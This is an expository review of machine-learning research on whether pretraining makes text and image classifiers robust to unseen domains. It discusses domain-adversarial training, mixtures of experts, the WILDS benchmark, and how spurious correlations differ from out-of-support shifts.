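The GloVe figure also shows that most of the older models had already benefited from unlabelled text. They started with pretrained vectors for single words, and only the network that combined those vectors learned from the labelled examples alone. Pretraining shapes BERT's whole network, including how it represents a word in context. The experiment is therefore better evidence for pretraining a whole network than for using unlabelled text at all.

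Architecture is another confound, because the comparison includes no Transformer trained from scratch. This matters most for sentence similarity, where the contrasts are largest. The older models turned each sentence into a separate vector and compared the vectors, whereas BERT processes both sentences together and can match their words directly. Some of RoBERTa's advantage on captions may come from this difference. The advantage is smaller but still clear on film reviews, which are a fairer test because each example is a single text.

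Krishna and colleagues ran the missing control, though only on in-distribution tests. They trained three versions of ELECTRA, a small Transformer: one from scratch, one pretrained on the unlabelled text of the task's own training set, and one pretrained on books and Wikipedia. On MNLI the three versions scored 65.5, 78.4 and 82.3. Across ten datasets, pretraining on the task's own text helped as much on average as pretraining on books and Wikipedia, and it helped more on seven of the ten. Much of the in-distribution benefit thus seems to come from predicting text, whatever the text is. Broad text might matter more in unseen domains, since a model pretrained only on book reviews would not have learned what "a breeze to clean up" means. Testing the same three versions on kitchen reviews would help to separate the effects of architecture, the training task and the breadth of the pretraining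 text.

In ReCoRD, the Daily Mail questions are harder than the CNN questions, so the drop in score between them is a misleading measure of robustness. After training on CNN questions, an older system called DocumentQA scored 9.3 points lower on Daily Mail questions than on CNN questions, and BERT Base scored 6.6 points lower, which makes BERT look more robust. But on the same Daily Mail questions, BERT Base scored 46.7 after training on CNN and only 48.2 after training on the Daily Mail, while DocumentQA scored 29.7 and 30.8. Training on the other news outlet therefore lowered the score by only 1.5 points for BERT Base and 1.1 for DocumentQA. In the other direction, from the Daily Mail to CNN, both systems' scores rose.

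Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a classifier can flag inputs unrelated to its task, such as a newsgroup post about motorcycles given to a film-review classifier. They flagged inputs on which the classifier had low confidence, set the threshold to catch 95% of the unrelated texts, and measured the share of film reviews flagged by mistake. Averaged over five sets of unrelated text, this false-alarm rate was 30.5% for BERT Large, 33.0% for BERT Base, 42.5% for DistilBERT and 43.0% for RoBERTa. The convolutional networks had rates of 63.1% and 66.9%, and the other older models ranged from 76.9% to 92.2%, where random flagging would give 95%. Pretraining clearly helped, but RoBERTa did worse than BERT despite being pretrained on more text and classifying film reviews more accurately.

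### When the training labels are wrong

Two years later, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*. They used ten models of the same kinds and the two film-review datasets, but instead of changing the domain, they flipped 0, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the training labels between positive and negative. They left the evaluation labels correct. LSTMs ranked first on their robustness measure, followed by simple models such as averaged word vectors, then Transformers, then convolutional networks.

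A model scores well on this measure if its accuracy changes little as the share of flipped labels changes, even if that accuracy is low. Averaged word2vec vectors had the best individual score, with accuracy falling only from 80.8% to 80.5% when 30% of the labels were wrong. RoBERTa fell from 94.9% to 88.7% but was still 8 points more accurate. The gap and stableness have the same weakness.

The published tables also conflict on how the models perform when 30% of labels are flipped. In one, which reports accuracy by type of model, Transformers reach 80.4% and LSTMs 82.9%. In another, which lists each model's best accuracy, RoBERTa reaches 88.7% and BERT Large 88.0%, ahead of every older model.

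Once most labels are flipped, they consistently mean the opposite of what they should, and the reported accuracies rise again. Flipping 70% is then about as noisy as flipping 30%, and flipping 90% about as noisy as flipping 10%. At 90%, the best Transformer scored 94.0% and the best LSTM 86.0%. RoBERTa scored 88.7% with 30% flipped but 50.9%, no better than guessing, with 70% flipped. The most likely reason is a failed training run, which is a hazard when fine-tuning large models on noisy data, but one failed run has a large effect on a comparison of ten models.

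Mishra and colleagues' findings don't contradict the 2020 result, because their test reviews came from the same datasets as their training reviews. Transformers also had the smallest difference between training and evaluation accuracy of any type of model, which suggests they had not memorised the wrong labels. If they had, the findings could have supported the idea that pretrained models fit their source data too tightly.

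### How the two scores rise and fall together

By 2022, nearly every model in such comparisons was pretrained, but researchers could still test whether the better pretrained models also did better on unseen data. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 21 models on eight language-understanding tasks, training them on a standard benchmark called GLUE and testing them on 15 other datasets. The models' average scores fell by about 20% in relative terms on the unseen data. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6.

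Across the 19 models that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned, the average score on the unseen datasets rises almost linearly with the average in-distribution score. The fitted line has a slope of about 1.2 and accounts for about 93% of the variation. RoBERTa and BERT have nearly the same architecture, so comparing them helps show the effect of pretraining. RoBERTa-base scored 3.2 points higher than BERT-base in-distribution and 4.6 points higher on the unseen datasets, where the line predicts a gain of 3.8. For the large versions, the gain on the unseen datasets was 5.8 points, and the line predicts 5.5. More pretraining thus improved performance in unseen domains, but by little more than the higher in-distribution scores predict. The line covers only pretrained models, so it can't be used to compare them with models trained from scratch.

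Human annotators scored far above this line, averaging 87.1 on the original tasks and 80.1 on the unseen datasets. BART-large scored almost the same on the original tasks but only 70.4 on the unseen datasets. Results varied widely between tasks. On sentiment, ELECTRA-large scored 94.7 on unseen reviews, beating the annotators. In judging whether sentences are grammatical, it fell from 74.3 on the original dataset to 37.9 on questions from school English exams, where people scored 59.0. On the two paraphrase tasks, scores on the original and unseen datasets had almost no linear relation.

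Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that many earlier tests were too easy, including the pairing of SST-2 with IMDb. Their T5-large model, trained on Amazon reviews, scored 92.7% on IMDb, higher than its 90.9% on Amazon. They built a benchmark, BOSS, with one training dataset and three unseen ones for each of five tasks, and preferred unseen datasets that differed in meaning from the training data and caused large drops. The same T5-large model scored 47.4% on one of these, DynaSent, which contains sentences that people wrote to fool sentiment classifiers. The drops on BOSS don't measure how often pretrained models fail in practice, because Yuan and colleagues chose datasets on which a pretrained model had failed.

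They then varied the size of the models, the length of training, the number of examples and the number of trainable parameters, and plotted the scores against each other. Three patterns were common:

- **A straight line**, in sentiment analysis, in recognising names and in most tests of toxic comments. Here the unseen score rose more slowly than the source score, unlike in the GLUE-X averages.
- **A line that bends upwards**, in question answering. Early gains on the source data brought little improvement elsewhere, and later ones brought much more.
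- **A V shape**, mostly in judging whether one sentence follows from another. The unseen score first fell as the source score rose, and then recovered.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models first learn spurious features, such as words that two sentences share, and only later learn the task itself. The V shape in their main example is weak evidence for this, since accuracy stays between about 28% and 38% on a task where guessing gives 33%. In another case, the unseen score fell steadily as the source score rose, but the unseen data were toxic comments that Yuan and colleagues had altered to mislead classifiers. This is the clearest sign in BOSS of a tighter fit to the source domain lowering performance elsewhere. However, all the models were pretrained, so the result concerns how much they learned from the labelled data and cannot show whether pretraining was to blame.

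Prompted models, which receive instructions or a few examples instead of fine-tuning, do not follow the usual relation between scores on source and unseen datasets. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, evaluated more than 350 models on 16 datasets. Fully fine-tuned models lay on a single trend regardless of architecture, and size was not strongly related to effective robustness. Prompted models lay well above that trend. The best of them matched the best fine-tuned model on unseen datasets despite scoring more than 10 points lower on the source dataset. In BOSS, GPT-3.5 Turbo with examples in its prompt scored 77.2% on DynaSent, 30 points above the fine-tuned T5-large, though it was worse at recognising names in unseen news stories. These results suggest that pretraining can supply abilities not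 tied to any source domain, unless the models had already trained on the test data, which Yuan and colleagues say is possible.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The models in all these comparisons are now old, and recent evaluations seldom include a model without pretraining. Research on detecting AI-written text is a partial exception. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) compares, on Chinese text, BERT-style models, a classifier based on word use, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger language model. The BERT-style models overfitted, while Qwen beat both alternatives and scored 95.9% on out-of-domain text. Qwen also differs from them in size, pretraining text and fine-tuning method, so the confounds in the 2020 comparisons remain.

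A lower score on a new dataset can also reflect a harder test. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), a classifier built from decision trees scored 96.9 on one collection of texts and 67.2 on another. Classifiers trained on the second collection score only about 80 on it, so more than half of the 30-point loss probably reflects a harder test. The classifier probably lost the remaining 13 points or so because it fit its source data closely, which can happen even without a large neural network.

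*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) uses a cleaner design, comparing scores on the same test set with and without training examples from that test set's domain. The task is to extract what two texts share and where they differ or conflict. Leaving either of two kinds of news out of training barely lowered Qwen-3-8B's scores, but leaving out peer reviews of scientific papers lowered them by 4.8 to 6.7 points. As with BERT on clothing and music, transfer depended on how similar the domains were.

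Modern pretrained models can still fail badly on new datasets. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026), models that scored 86 to 88 on one set of medical claims scored 36 to 44 on another, because they had relied on a spurious feature of the first set. Mistral-7B, trained on only 1,008 examples from the second set and tested on the first, scored 69.3. The choice of labelled data made a larger difference here than the choice of pretrained model.

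*Beyond Clean Text* (2026) also studies noise, but in the inputs instead of the labels. It tests models that detect events in Bangla news, using clean text and text with spelling errors or speech recognition mistakes. BERT-style models scored higher on clean text, while the scores of larger generative models fell less on noisy text. The generative models' smaller drop was from a lower starting score. Both groups are pretrained, so the result compares two kinds of pretrained model.

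In-distribution performance is still a useful guide to performance elsewhere. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that a language model's error on familiar text predicts its error on unfamiliar data, in this case computer code, better than geometric properties of its internal representations do. Results on one unseen dataset are a less reliable guide to results on another, as Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) found with the OPT and OLMo 2 models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* RoBERTa's perfect transfer between captions is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on kitchen reviews.

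## Adding multi-domain training methods to a pretrained model

In their summarisation study, Wang and colleagues treated BERT, domain tags and meta-learning as alternatives. A developer can also combine them by fine-tuning a pretrained model with a method that uses domain labels. Such methods are meant to stop a model from fitting its source domains too tightly, so if pretrained models do this, the methods should help them in unseen domains. In most tests on text, they have added little. This may not be due to pretraining, because the most popular of these methods also did little on its own for a model without pretraining.

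### Hiding the domain from the model

In 2020, Ramponi and Plank found that domain-adversarial training was the most widely used neural method for adapting language models to a domain without labels. Its premise is that if a model's internal representation of a review does not reveal whether the review is about a book or a kettle, a sentiment classifier that uses this representation cannot depend on the quirks of book reviews. Training works as follows:

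1. An encoder, such as BERT, turns each review into a vector.
2. A task classifier predicts the sentiment from the vector. The labelled source reviews train this classifier and the encoder in the usual way.
3. A domain classifier predicts from the same vector which domain the review came from. This needs no sentiment labels, so unlabelled reviews from the target domain can be included.
4. The gradient of the domain classifier's error passes back into the encoder with its sign reversed. The domain classifier therefore keeps improving at its job, while the encoder changes in whatever way makes that job harder.

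With η for the step size and γ for the weight of the adversarial part, the two updates are:

domain classifier: θ_D ← θ_D − η ∇L_domain

encoder: θ_E ← θ_E − η (∇L_task − γ ∇L_domain)

Suppose the domain classifier identifies kitchen reviews by a component of the vector that is large whenever a review mentions countertops. The reversed gradient shrinks that component. The classifier then comes to rely on another feature, perhaps words about plots and characters, and the encoder starts to remove that one too. Ideally, training ends when the classifier does no better than chance. But Ramponi and Plank note that the two objectives need careful balancing, and that the reversed gradient can vanish if the classifier separates the domains too easily.

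### Combining one expert per domain

A mixture of experts preserves the differences between domains. The developer trains one model for each source domain and usually a shared model on all of them. Each model gives its own probability that a new review is positive, and the mixture takes a weighted average:

p(x) = α_shared · p_shared(x) + Σ α_k · p_k(x), where the weights α sum to 1

The simplest choice is to give every model the same weight. The weights can also depend on the review, so that an expert on electronics counts for more than an expert on books when the review is about a toaster.

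### Product reviews and Twitter rumours

Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, applied both methods to DistilBERT, a small network trained to imitate BERT. One task was to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, with 2,000 reviews per category. The other was to decide whether tweets about five news events, such as the Germanwings crash and the Sydney siege, spread rumours. They held out each category or event in turn, trained on the rest, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

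The adversarial variants had an advantage over plain DistilBERT because they also trained on unlabelled text from the held-out domain, the same text that Wright and Augenstein later used for testing. They attached the domain classifier to either the third or the sixth (last) layer of DistilBERT.

The table's source columns give scores on validation examples from the training domains. Sentiment scores are accuracies, and rumour scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are rumours with the share of rumours that the model flags.

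| Model | Sentiment, source | Sentiment, unseen | Rumours, source | Rumours, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DistilBERT | 91.7 | 89.5 | 82.4 | 62.3 |
| Adversarial, layer 6 | 91.5 | 89.3 | 83.3 | 61.4 |
| Adversarial, layer 3 | 91.2 | 89.6 | 83.4 | 61.7 |
| Experts trained separately, equal weights | 92.7 | 90.0 | 82.8 | 62.2 |
| Experts trained jointly, equal weights | 92.2 | 89.9 | 83.5 | 64.1 |
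| Experts weighted by attention | 92.0 | 89.6 | 83.3 | 62.2 |
| Experts weighted by a domain classifier | 89.8 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 63.8 |

On sentiment, plain DistilBERT did better than the two older, non-Transformer systems that Wright and Augenstein quote. A convolutional network with domain experts and adversarial training scored 79.2, and a mixture of experts scored 88.9. Pretraining thus gave slightly better results without domain labels than the mixture of experts gave with them. Adding adversarial training changed DistilBERT's score by no more than 0.2 points, and averaging the experts added about half a point.

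Switching to a stronger pretrained model helped more. BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scored 91.0 on unseen categories, 1.5 points above DistilBERT. Adversarial training lowered BERT's score to 90.6 or 90.8, depending on the layer.

Even the half-point gain from averaging may have nothing to do with domains. The mixture for reviews contains four copies of DistilBERT, so it has 268 million parameters instead of 67 million, and averaging several models often improves accuracy even if they all train on the same data. Wright and Augenstein did not compare the mixture with four copies trained on the pooled reviews, which would have settled the question.

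Rumour detection left much more room for improvement, since DistilBERT scored 20 points lower on unseen events than on the events it had trained on. Adversarial training raised its score on the training events by about a point and lowered its score on unseen events by slightly less. These changes are small, but they are the opposite of what the method is meant to achieve.

The best mixture raised the score on unseen events by 1.8 points, with some improvement on all five. Averaging alone does not explain this, because a mixture of separately trained experts scored no better than plain DistilBERT. The best mixture's training imitates the test by treating one source event at each step as if it were new. The average of the shared model and the *other* events' experts is trained to classify that event's tweets, while the event's own expert learns from them directly. Like the meta-learning used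 for summarisation, this trains the model to do well on a domain other than the one an expert specialises in. The best mixture still scored more than 19 points lower on unseen events than on source events.

### Why hiding the domain did not raise accuracy

Adversarial training changed the model's representations. Wright and Augenstein plotted the vectors of 500 random examples from each part of the data. In the attention-weighted mixture, reviews from the unseen kitchen category formed their own cluster. Adversarial training at the third layer made them harder to distinguish from the other reviews, but accuracy on kitchen reviews stayed at 90.4%.

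Wright and Augenstein's explanation is that large pretrained models are already fairly robust across domains, so adversarial training has little left to fix. This fits the sentiment results, where DistilBERT lost only about 2 points on unseen categories, but not the rumour results, where the drop was 20 points. Harder events may account for some of that drop, but the model very likely still had room to improve.

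One problem is that features specific to one domain can be useful in another. *PADA* (2021) gives the example of "food was cold". The phrase is typical of restaurant reviews, so a domain classifier can use it to recognise them, and the reversed gradient then pushes the encoder to discard it. But the phrase is also good evidence that an airline passenger was unhappy. The model in *PADA* therefore keeps such features. Before it classifies a text from a new domain, it generates the name of the most similar source domain and some related words, and uses them as a prompt.

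Another problem arises when domains differ in how common each label is. Suppose half the tweets about one event are rumours but only a quarter of the tweets about another are. If the encoder makes the two sets of vectors indistinguishable, any classifier that uses them will flag the same share of tweets in both. Its error rates on the two events must then add up to at least 25%. The Amazon data avoid this problem because each category has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews.

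### Why the experts had little to add to one another

Wright and Augenstein also measured how often the experts on different product categories agreed about the same test reviews. They repeated the measurement with experts built from convolutional networks that had pretrained word vectors but were otherwise trained from scratch. The DistilBERT experts agreed considerably more. If every expert gives a review the same probability, every possible set of weights gives that probability too, so even a perfect weighting method cannot improve on a simple average. The more elaborate methods in fact did worse than equal weights on sentiment. (The version weighted by a domain classifier also lacked the shared model, which may explain why it did worst.)

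They suggest that the experts agree because each starts from the same heavily pretrained network, which fine-tuning changes only slightly. Some of the agreement must also come from the experts' accuracy. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of reviews, and make their mistakes independently, agree on 82% of them. If each is right on only 79%, close to the convolutional system's score, they agree on 67%.

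Whatever the cause, the agreement is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining ties a model closely to its source domain. If it did, experts on books and electronics should have learned less similar ways of judging a review than experts with less pretraining, but they learned more similar ones.

### The same methods without pretraining

Adversarial training looks more useful in *What's in a Domain?* (Li, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018), which tested convolutional networks without pretraining. The main task was to identify which of 97 languages a document was written in. The networks trained on labelled documents from five domains, including Wikipedia and Debian software, and were tested on seven others, including parliamentary proceedings, medical documents and tweets. Unlike Wright and Augenstein, Li and colleagues used no text from the test domains during training.

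| Network | Unseen domains, before | Unseen domains, after adding adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| Shared part plus one private part per source domain | 93.7 | 94.9 |
| Shared part plus a single private part | 93.3 | 94.4 |

Adversarial training by itself made almost no difference. It helped when the adversarial objective applied only to a shared part of the network and a private part could keep information about the domain. In the best version, each source domain has its own private part. Since a new document belongs to none of these domains, the network makes a prediction with each private part and keeps the most confident one. In the third network, the researchers also trained the private part to predict the domain, so the adversarial objective may not account for all of that improvement.

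The best version scored 2.2 points higher than the ordinary network on unseen domains, but only 0.2 points higher on the source domains. This is roughly the pattern one would hope to see from a method that improves transfer. On medical documents, however, adversarial training lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 93.1% to 90.2%. Li and colleagues regard this domain as an outlier, partly because the names of drugs and diseases are the same in many languages.

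They repeated the experiment on Amazon reviews, training on 16 categories and testing on the same four that Wright and Augenstein used. The ordinary network averaged 83.6% without adversarial training and 83.5% with it. The best two-part network averaged 84.4%, well above the 79.2% that Wright and Augenstein quote for the method, probably because it trained on 16 categories instead of three.

Adversarial training did almost nothing for a single network, with or without pretraining, so it would be wrong to say that pretraining made a previously effective method redundant. The results differ only for networks that combine shared and private parts. Wright and Augenstein's attention-weighted mixture is similar, with a shared model and separate experts, and adversarial training lowered its accuracy on unseen categories from 89.6% to 89.2% or 88.9%. Pretraining may explain the difference, but the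 two designs also combine their parts differently.

### Ordinary fine-tuning on the WILDS benchmark

The *WILDS* (2020) benchmark tests methods of this kind on larger datasets, two of which consist of ordinary text. In one, DistilBERT has to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews. Each reviewer is a domain, and the test reviewers don't appear in the training data. The score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, meaning that the model does worse on only a tenth of reviewers. In the other dataset, CivilComments, the model has to classify online comments as toxic or not. The domains are groups of comments that mention particular demographic identities, and the score is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

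*WILDS* compares ordinary fine-tuning with three methods that use domain labels. CORAL makes the means and covariances of features similar across domains. IRM penalises features whose best classifier differs between domains. Group DRO concentrates training on the domain that currently has the highest error.

A year later, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added unlabelled text to both datasets, including 1.6 million comments and about 269,000 reviews by the test reviewers. They used this text to test domain-adversarial training and two methods that ignore domain labels. The first, pseudo-labelling, trains the model on its own predictions for the unlabelled text. The second continues BERT-style pretraining on that text, by predicting masked words, before fine-tuning.

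| Release | Training method | Amazon | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.8 | 56.0 |
| 2020 | CORAL | 52.9 | 65.6 |
| 2020 | IRM | 52.4 | 66.3 |
| 2020 | Group DRO | 53.3 | 70.0 |
| 2021 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.2 | 66.6 |
| 2021 | CORAL | 53.3 | not tested |
| 2021 | Domain-adversarial | 53.3 | not tested |
| 2021 | Pseudo-labels | 52.3 | 66.9 |
| 2021 | Masked-word prediction | 53.9 | 65.7 |
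| 2021 | Ordinary fine-tuning with true labels for the extra text | 56.4 | 69.4 |

No method beat ordinary fine-tuning on the Amazon reviews. Most of the differences were about as large as the variation between training runs, so they are better evidence that the methods don't help than that they do harm. The harm was clearer on a related task, completing code from unfamiliar repositories, where scores varied very little between runs. The three methods tested in 2020 scored between 64.3% and 65.9% on that task, compared with 67.9% for ordinary training.

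The apparent exception is CivilComments, where all three methods gained about 10 points or more in 2020 by giving more weight to the rare groups. Group DRO does this by design, and the implementations of CORAL and IRM also sampled those groups more often. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the training data between toxic and non-toxic comments for the 2021 release, ordinary fine-tuning scored 66.6%, about the same as CORAL and IRM had. The groups in CivilComments all occur in the training data, so it does not test unseen domains. Domain labels can evidently help a pretrained model with groups that it has seen too rarely.

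Even training on the unlabelled text with its true labels raised scores by only 2 to 3 points (last row of the table), so a method without those labels was unlikely to add much. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that extra pretraining did not help because BERT's original corpus is already fairly similar to online comments and product reviews. Both releases show that these methods add little to a pretrained model, but neither includes a text model trained from scratch, so the results don't establish that pretraining is the reason.

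### Choosing which domains to label

Developers can also use several domains simply by labelling examples from more of them. An appendix to *WILDS* reports a test similar to the example of book reviews and kitchen goods. The researchers used ordinary fine-tuning to train one version of BERT on up to a million book reviews, and another on the same number of reviews spread over books, films and television, home and kitchen goods, and electronics. They then tested both on 23 other product categories.

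The version with four source categories did better on 20 of the 23 categories, and its average improvement across all 23 was 1.5 points. The improvement was largest for patio and garden products (4.2 points) and toys (3.3 points). There was no improvement on reviews from the Kindle store, which are mostly about books. The choice of labelled data evidently still mattered after pretraining, but a model trained on labels only for books came within a few points of the four-category version on every category.

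Leaving an entire kind of text out of the labelled data can lower performance more. In the Qwen3-8B test from *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, omitting either factual or political news lowered F1 by at most 1.9 points, but omitting peer reviews lowered it by about 5 to 7 points.

The small losses on news are not very surprising, because one collection of news articles supplied all of the factual texts and nearly a third of the political ones. Most of the larger loss on peer reviews must come from how they differ from news, rather than from having less training data. Leaving out peer reviews removes 45% of the benchmark's data, but when the researchers trained on only a quarter of the data from all three domains, scores fell by no more than about 3 points.

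Transfer looks better if we compare these results with the model's scores before fine-tuning. The table shows F1 on peer reviews.

| What the model extracts | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on news only | Fine-tuned on all three domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information | 39.3 | 53.0 | 59.6 |
| Conflicting information | 18.9 | 46.3 | 51.1 |
| Found only in the first review | 57.1 | 70.2 | 75.5 |
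| Found only in the second review | 53.7 | 70.2 | 75.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on news alone, without any multi-domain method, produced 67% to 85% of the improvement that the model gained from training on all three domains. That left about 5 to 7 points for adversarial training or a mixture of experts to recover, but the researchers tried neither.

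## New kinds of input and misleading patterns in the training data

In the comparisons so far, pretraining helped a great deal on some unseen domains and hardly at all on others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer an explanation. A model can fail on new data because the data contain kinds of input missing from its labelled examples, or because it learned a misleading pattern from those examples. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with new kinds of input but does not remove misleading patterns. Their evidence comes from image models, and the results on language only partly agree with the rule.

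### Shifts inside and outside the support

The support of a dataset is the range of inputs that one could reasonably draw from the distribution behind it. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If the test photographs reverse these proportions, the shift is in-support, because the training data included some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. The classifier may still fail, since the setting is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. If all the training photographs were taken during the day and the test photographs at night, the shift is out-of-support.

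A sentiment classifier trained on book reviews faces both problems when it is applied to kitchen reviews. "A breeze" and "leaking" probably don't appear in the book reviews. "Predictable" does appear, mostly in complaints about plots, and a classifier that has learned to treat it as negative will misjudge a review that praises an oven's predictable temperature.

### Why the starting point matters only for new inputs

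Cohen-Wang and colleagues first derive their rule for logistic regression, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of an input's features. A total above zero means a positive label. Training looks for the weights w that minimise the loss

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y · w·x)), summed over the training examples

where x is an input and y is its label, 1 or −1. Pretraining enters only through the initial weights, from which gradient descent moves downhill in small steps.

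Their theorem assumes that the training inputs leave some directions of the feature space unused and that the loss has a minimum. With a suitable step size, gradient descent then ends at

final weights = w* + the part of the initial weights perpendicular to every training input

where w* depends only on the training data. The proof relies on the form of the gradient:

∇L(w) = −Σ y · x / (1 + exp(y · w·x))

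Each training step changes the weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so it moves them only in directions that those inputs span. Any part of the initial weights perpendicular to all the training inputs never changes. It also adds nothing to the score of any training input, so it cannot affect the steps in the spanned directions. In those directions the loss has a single lowest point, which training reaches from any initial weights.

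For example, let the first feature count the word "easy" in a review and the second count "leaking". The labelled data are four book reviews that contain "easy" once and never contain "leaking", so each of them is the point (1, 0). Three are positive and one is negative. The loss is

L(w) = 3 log(1 + exp(−w₁)) + log(1 + exp(w₁))

and is lowest when exp(w₁) = 3. The first weight therefore ends at ln 3, about 1.10, whatever its initial value. The second weight doesn't appear in the loss, so it stays where it started. The table shows the effect on a kitchen review at (1, 2), which contains "easy" once and "leaking" twice.

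| Initial second weight | Final weights | Score of (1, 0) | Score of (1, 2) | Probability that (1, 2) is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.10, 0) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 75% |
| −1 | (1.10, −1) | 1.10 | −0.90 | 29% |
| 1 | (1.10, 1) | 1.10 | 3.10 | 96% |

A start of −1 corresponds to pretraining that has already linked "leaking" with complaints. Pretraining can also make matters worse, which corresponds to a start of 1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an image model pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no such class, the model was still highly sensitive to tennis balls, while a model trained from scratch was not.

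Pretraining cannot remove a bias in this setting, because the first weight ends at 1.10 whatever its starting value. This is true even if "easy" is no more common in positive reviews than in negative ones overall, and the pattern in the four labelled reviews is due to chance.

Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. They learn their features during training, so the starting point can also affect how they treat inputs inside the support. They also often classify every training example correctly, and the logistic loss then has no minimum because larger weights always lower it. The theorem makes the rule plausible, but the evidence that the rule applies to neural networks comes from experiments.

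### Photographs, sketches and tinted images

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted a line to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and measured the effective robustness of 55 pretrained models against it. They used two shifted tests: ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs that closely resembles the original, and ImageNet Sketch, a set of sketches of the same classes. Some pretrained models were far above the line on ImageNet Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, none exceeded it by more than 1.80 percentage points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion captioned images.

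Natural test sets differ from the training data in many ways at once, so the researchers also created four artificial shifts by altering ImageNet.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, the rest a random one | All have a random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
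| Class frequencies | 500 classes are common and 500 are rare | The frequencies are reversed | In-support | Close to zero |
| New tint | No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

These results match the rule closely. The line for each shift came from a single network at different stages of training, but Miller, Taori and colleagues had found that points from one network's training usually follow the same line as points from many networks.

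Pretrained models showed some effective robustness in only one case, when 90% of the training images had their class's own tint. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that so few images were randomly tinted that the shift was close to out-of-support, and that pretrained models extrapolated better from those few.

They also divided the natural test sets into in-support and out-of-support parts, using a classifier that estimated how likely each image was to have come from ImageNet. Pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support part of both the sketches and ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and cartoons. The difference remained after the researchers matched the two parts for difficulty, but the comparison on sketches is imprecise because only 162 of nearly 51,000 counted as in-support. Pretraining does not always help on out-of-support images. On ImageNet-V2,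 it added little on either part, although the classifier had placed 8,080 of the 10,000 images outside the support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues think that ImageNet-V2 is mainly harder than ImageNet, not visually new.

### Removing the bias separately

If pretraining leaves biases in place, developers need another way to remove them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested one on satellite images from the *WILDS* benchmark. The training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, and some regions of the world are rare in the training data. A model's score is its accuracy on the region where it does worst. The researchers expected pretraining to help with the later years. For the rare regions, they retrained the network's last layer on data weighted equally across regions.

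Each method gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. The two methods corrected mostly different images, which supports the claim that they address different problems. The methods' effects were less clearly separate on a version of CIFAR-10 with misleading tints in the training images and black borders in the test images. Combining pretraining with balanced tints gave the highest accuracy on that shifted test, but not the highest effective robustness.

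In one experiment, researchers trained models to recognise blond hair using CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. In this dataset 24% of women are blond but only 2% of men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut and then fail on blond men. A pretrained model fine-tuned on the full dataset was barely more robust than models trained from scratch. The researchers then made a much smaller dataset using only photographs of women, pairing each one with a copy edited to change only the hair colour. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model on just 64 of these images gave it both high accuracy and high effective robustness.

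Models trained from scratch on the edited images were robust too, but they were much less accurate, even with many more images. Pretraining also helped models fine-tuned only on images of women handle images of men, which were a new kind of input. The labelled data therefore had to be free of the misleading pattern but did not have to cover every kind of person.

### A word-overlap shortcut in language

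Misleading patterns are common in language datasets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives an example from SNLI, where the task, as in MNLI, is to judge whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). A small model that saw only the hypothesis was right 61.6% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. With both sentences, it reached 89.4%. Testing on a held-out part of the same dataset cannot expose such patterns, because they also help predict the correct answers there. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point about text length in fake-news and sarcasm detection.

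McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to reveal a family of shortcuts. In MNLI, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise usually follows from it, so a model can do well on such pairs by looking for shared words and ignoring their order. The table gives three versions of the shortcut, a case where each one fails, and the number of MNLI training examples for and against it.

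| Shortcut: assume that the premise implies ... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Examples for | Examples against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

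A model may learn little even from the 261 counterexamples. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle these with another shortcut, one based on negation.

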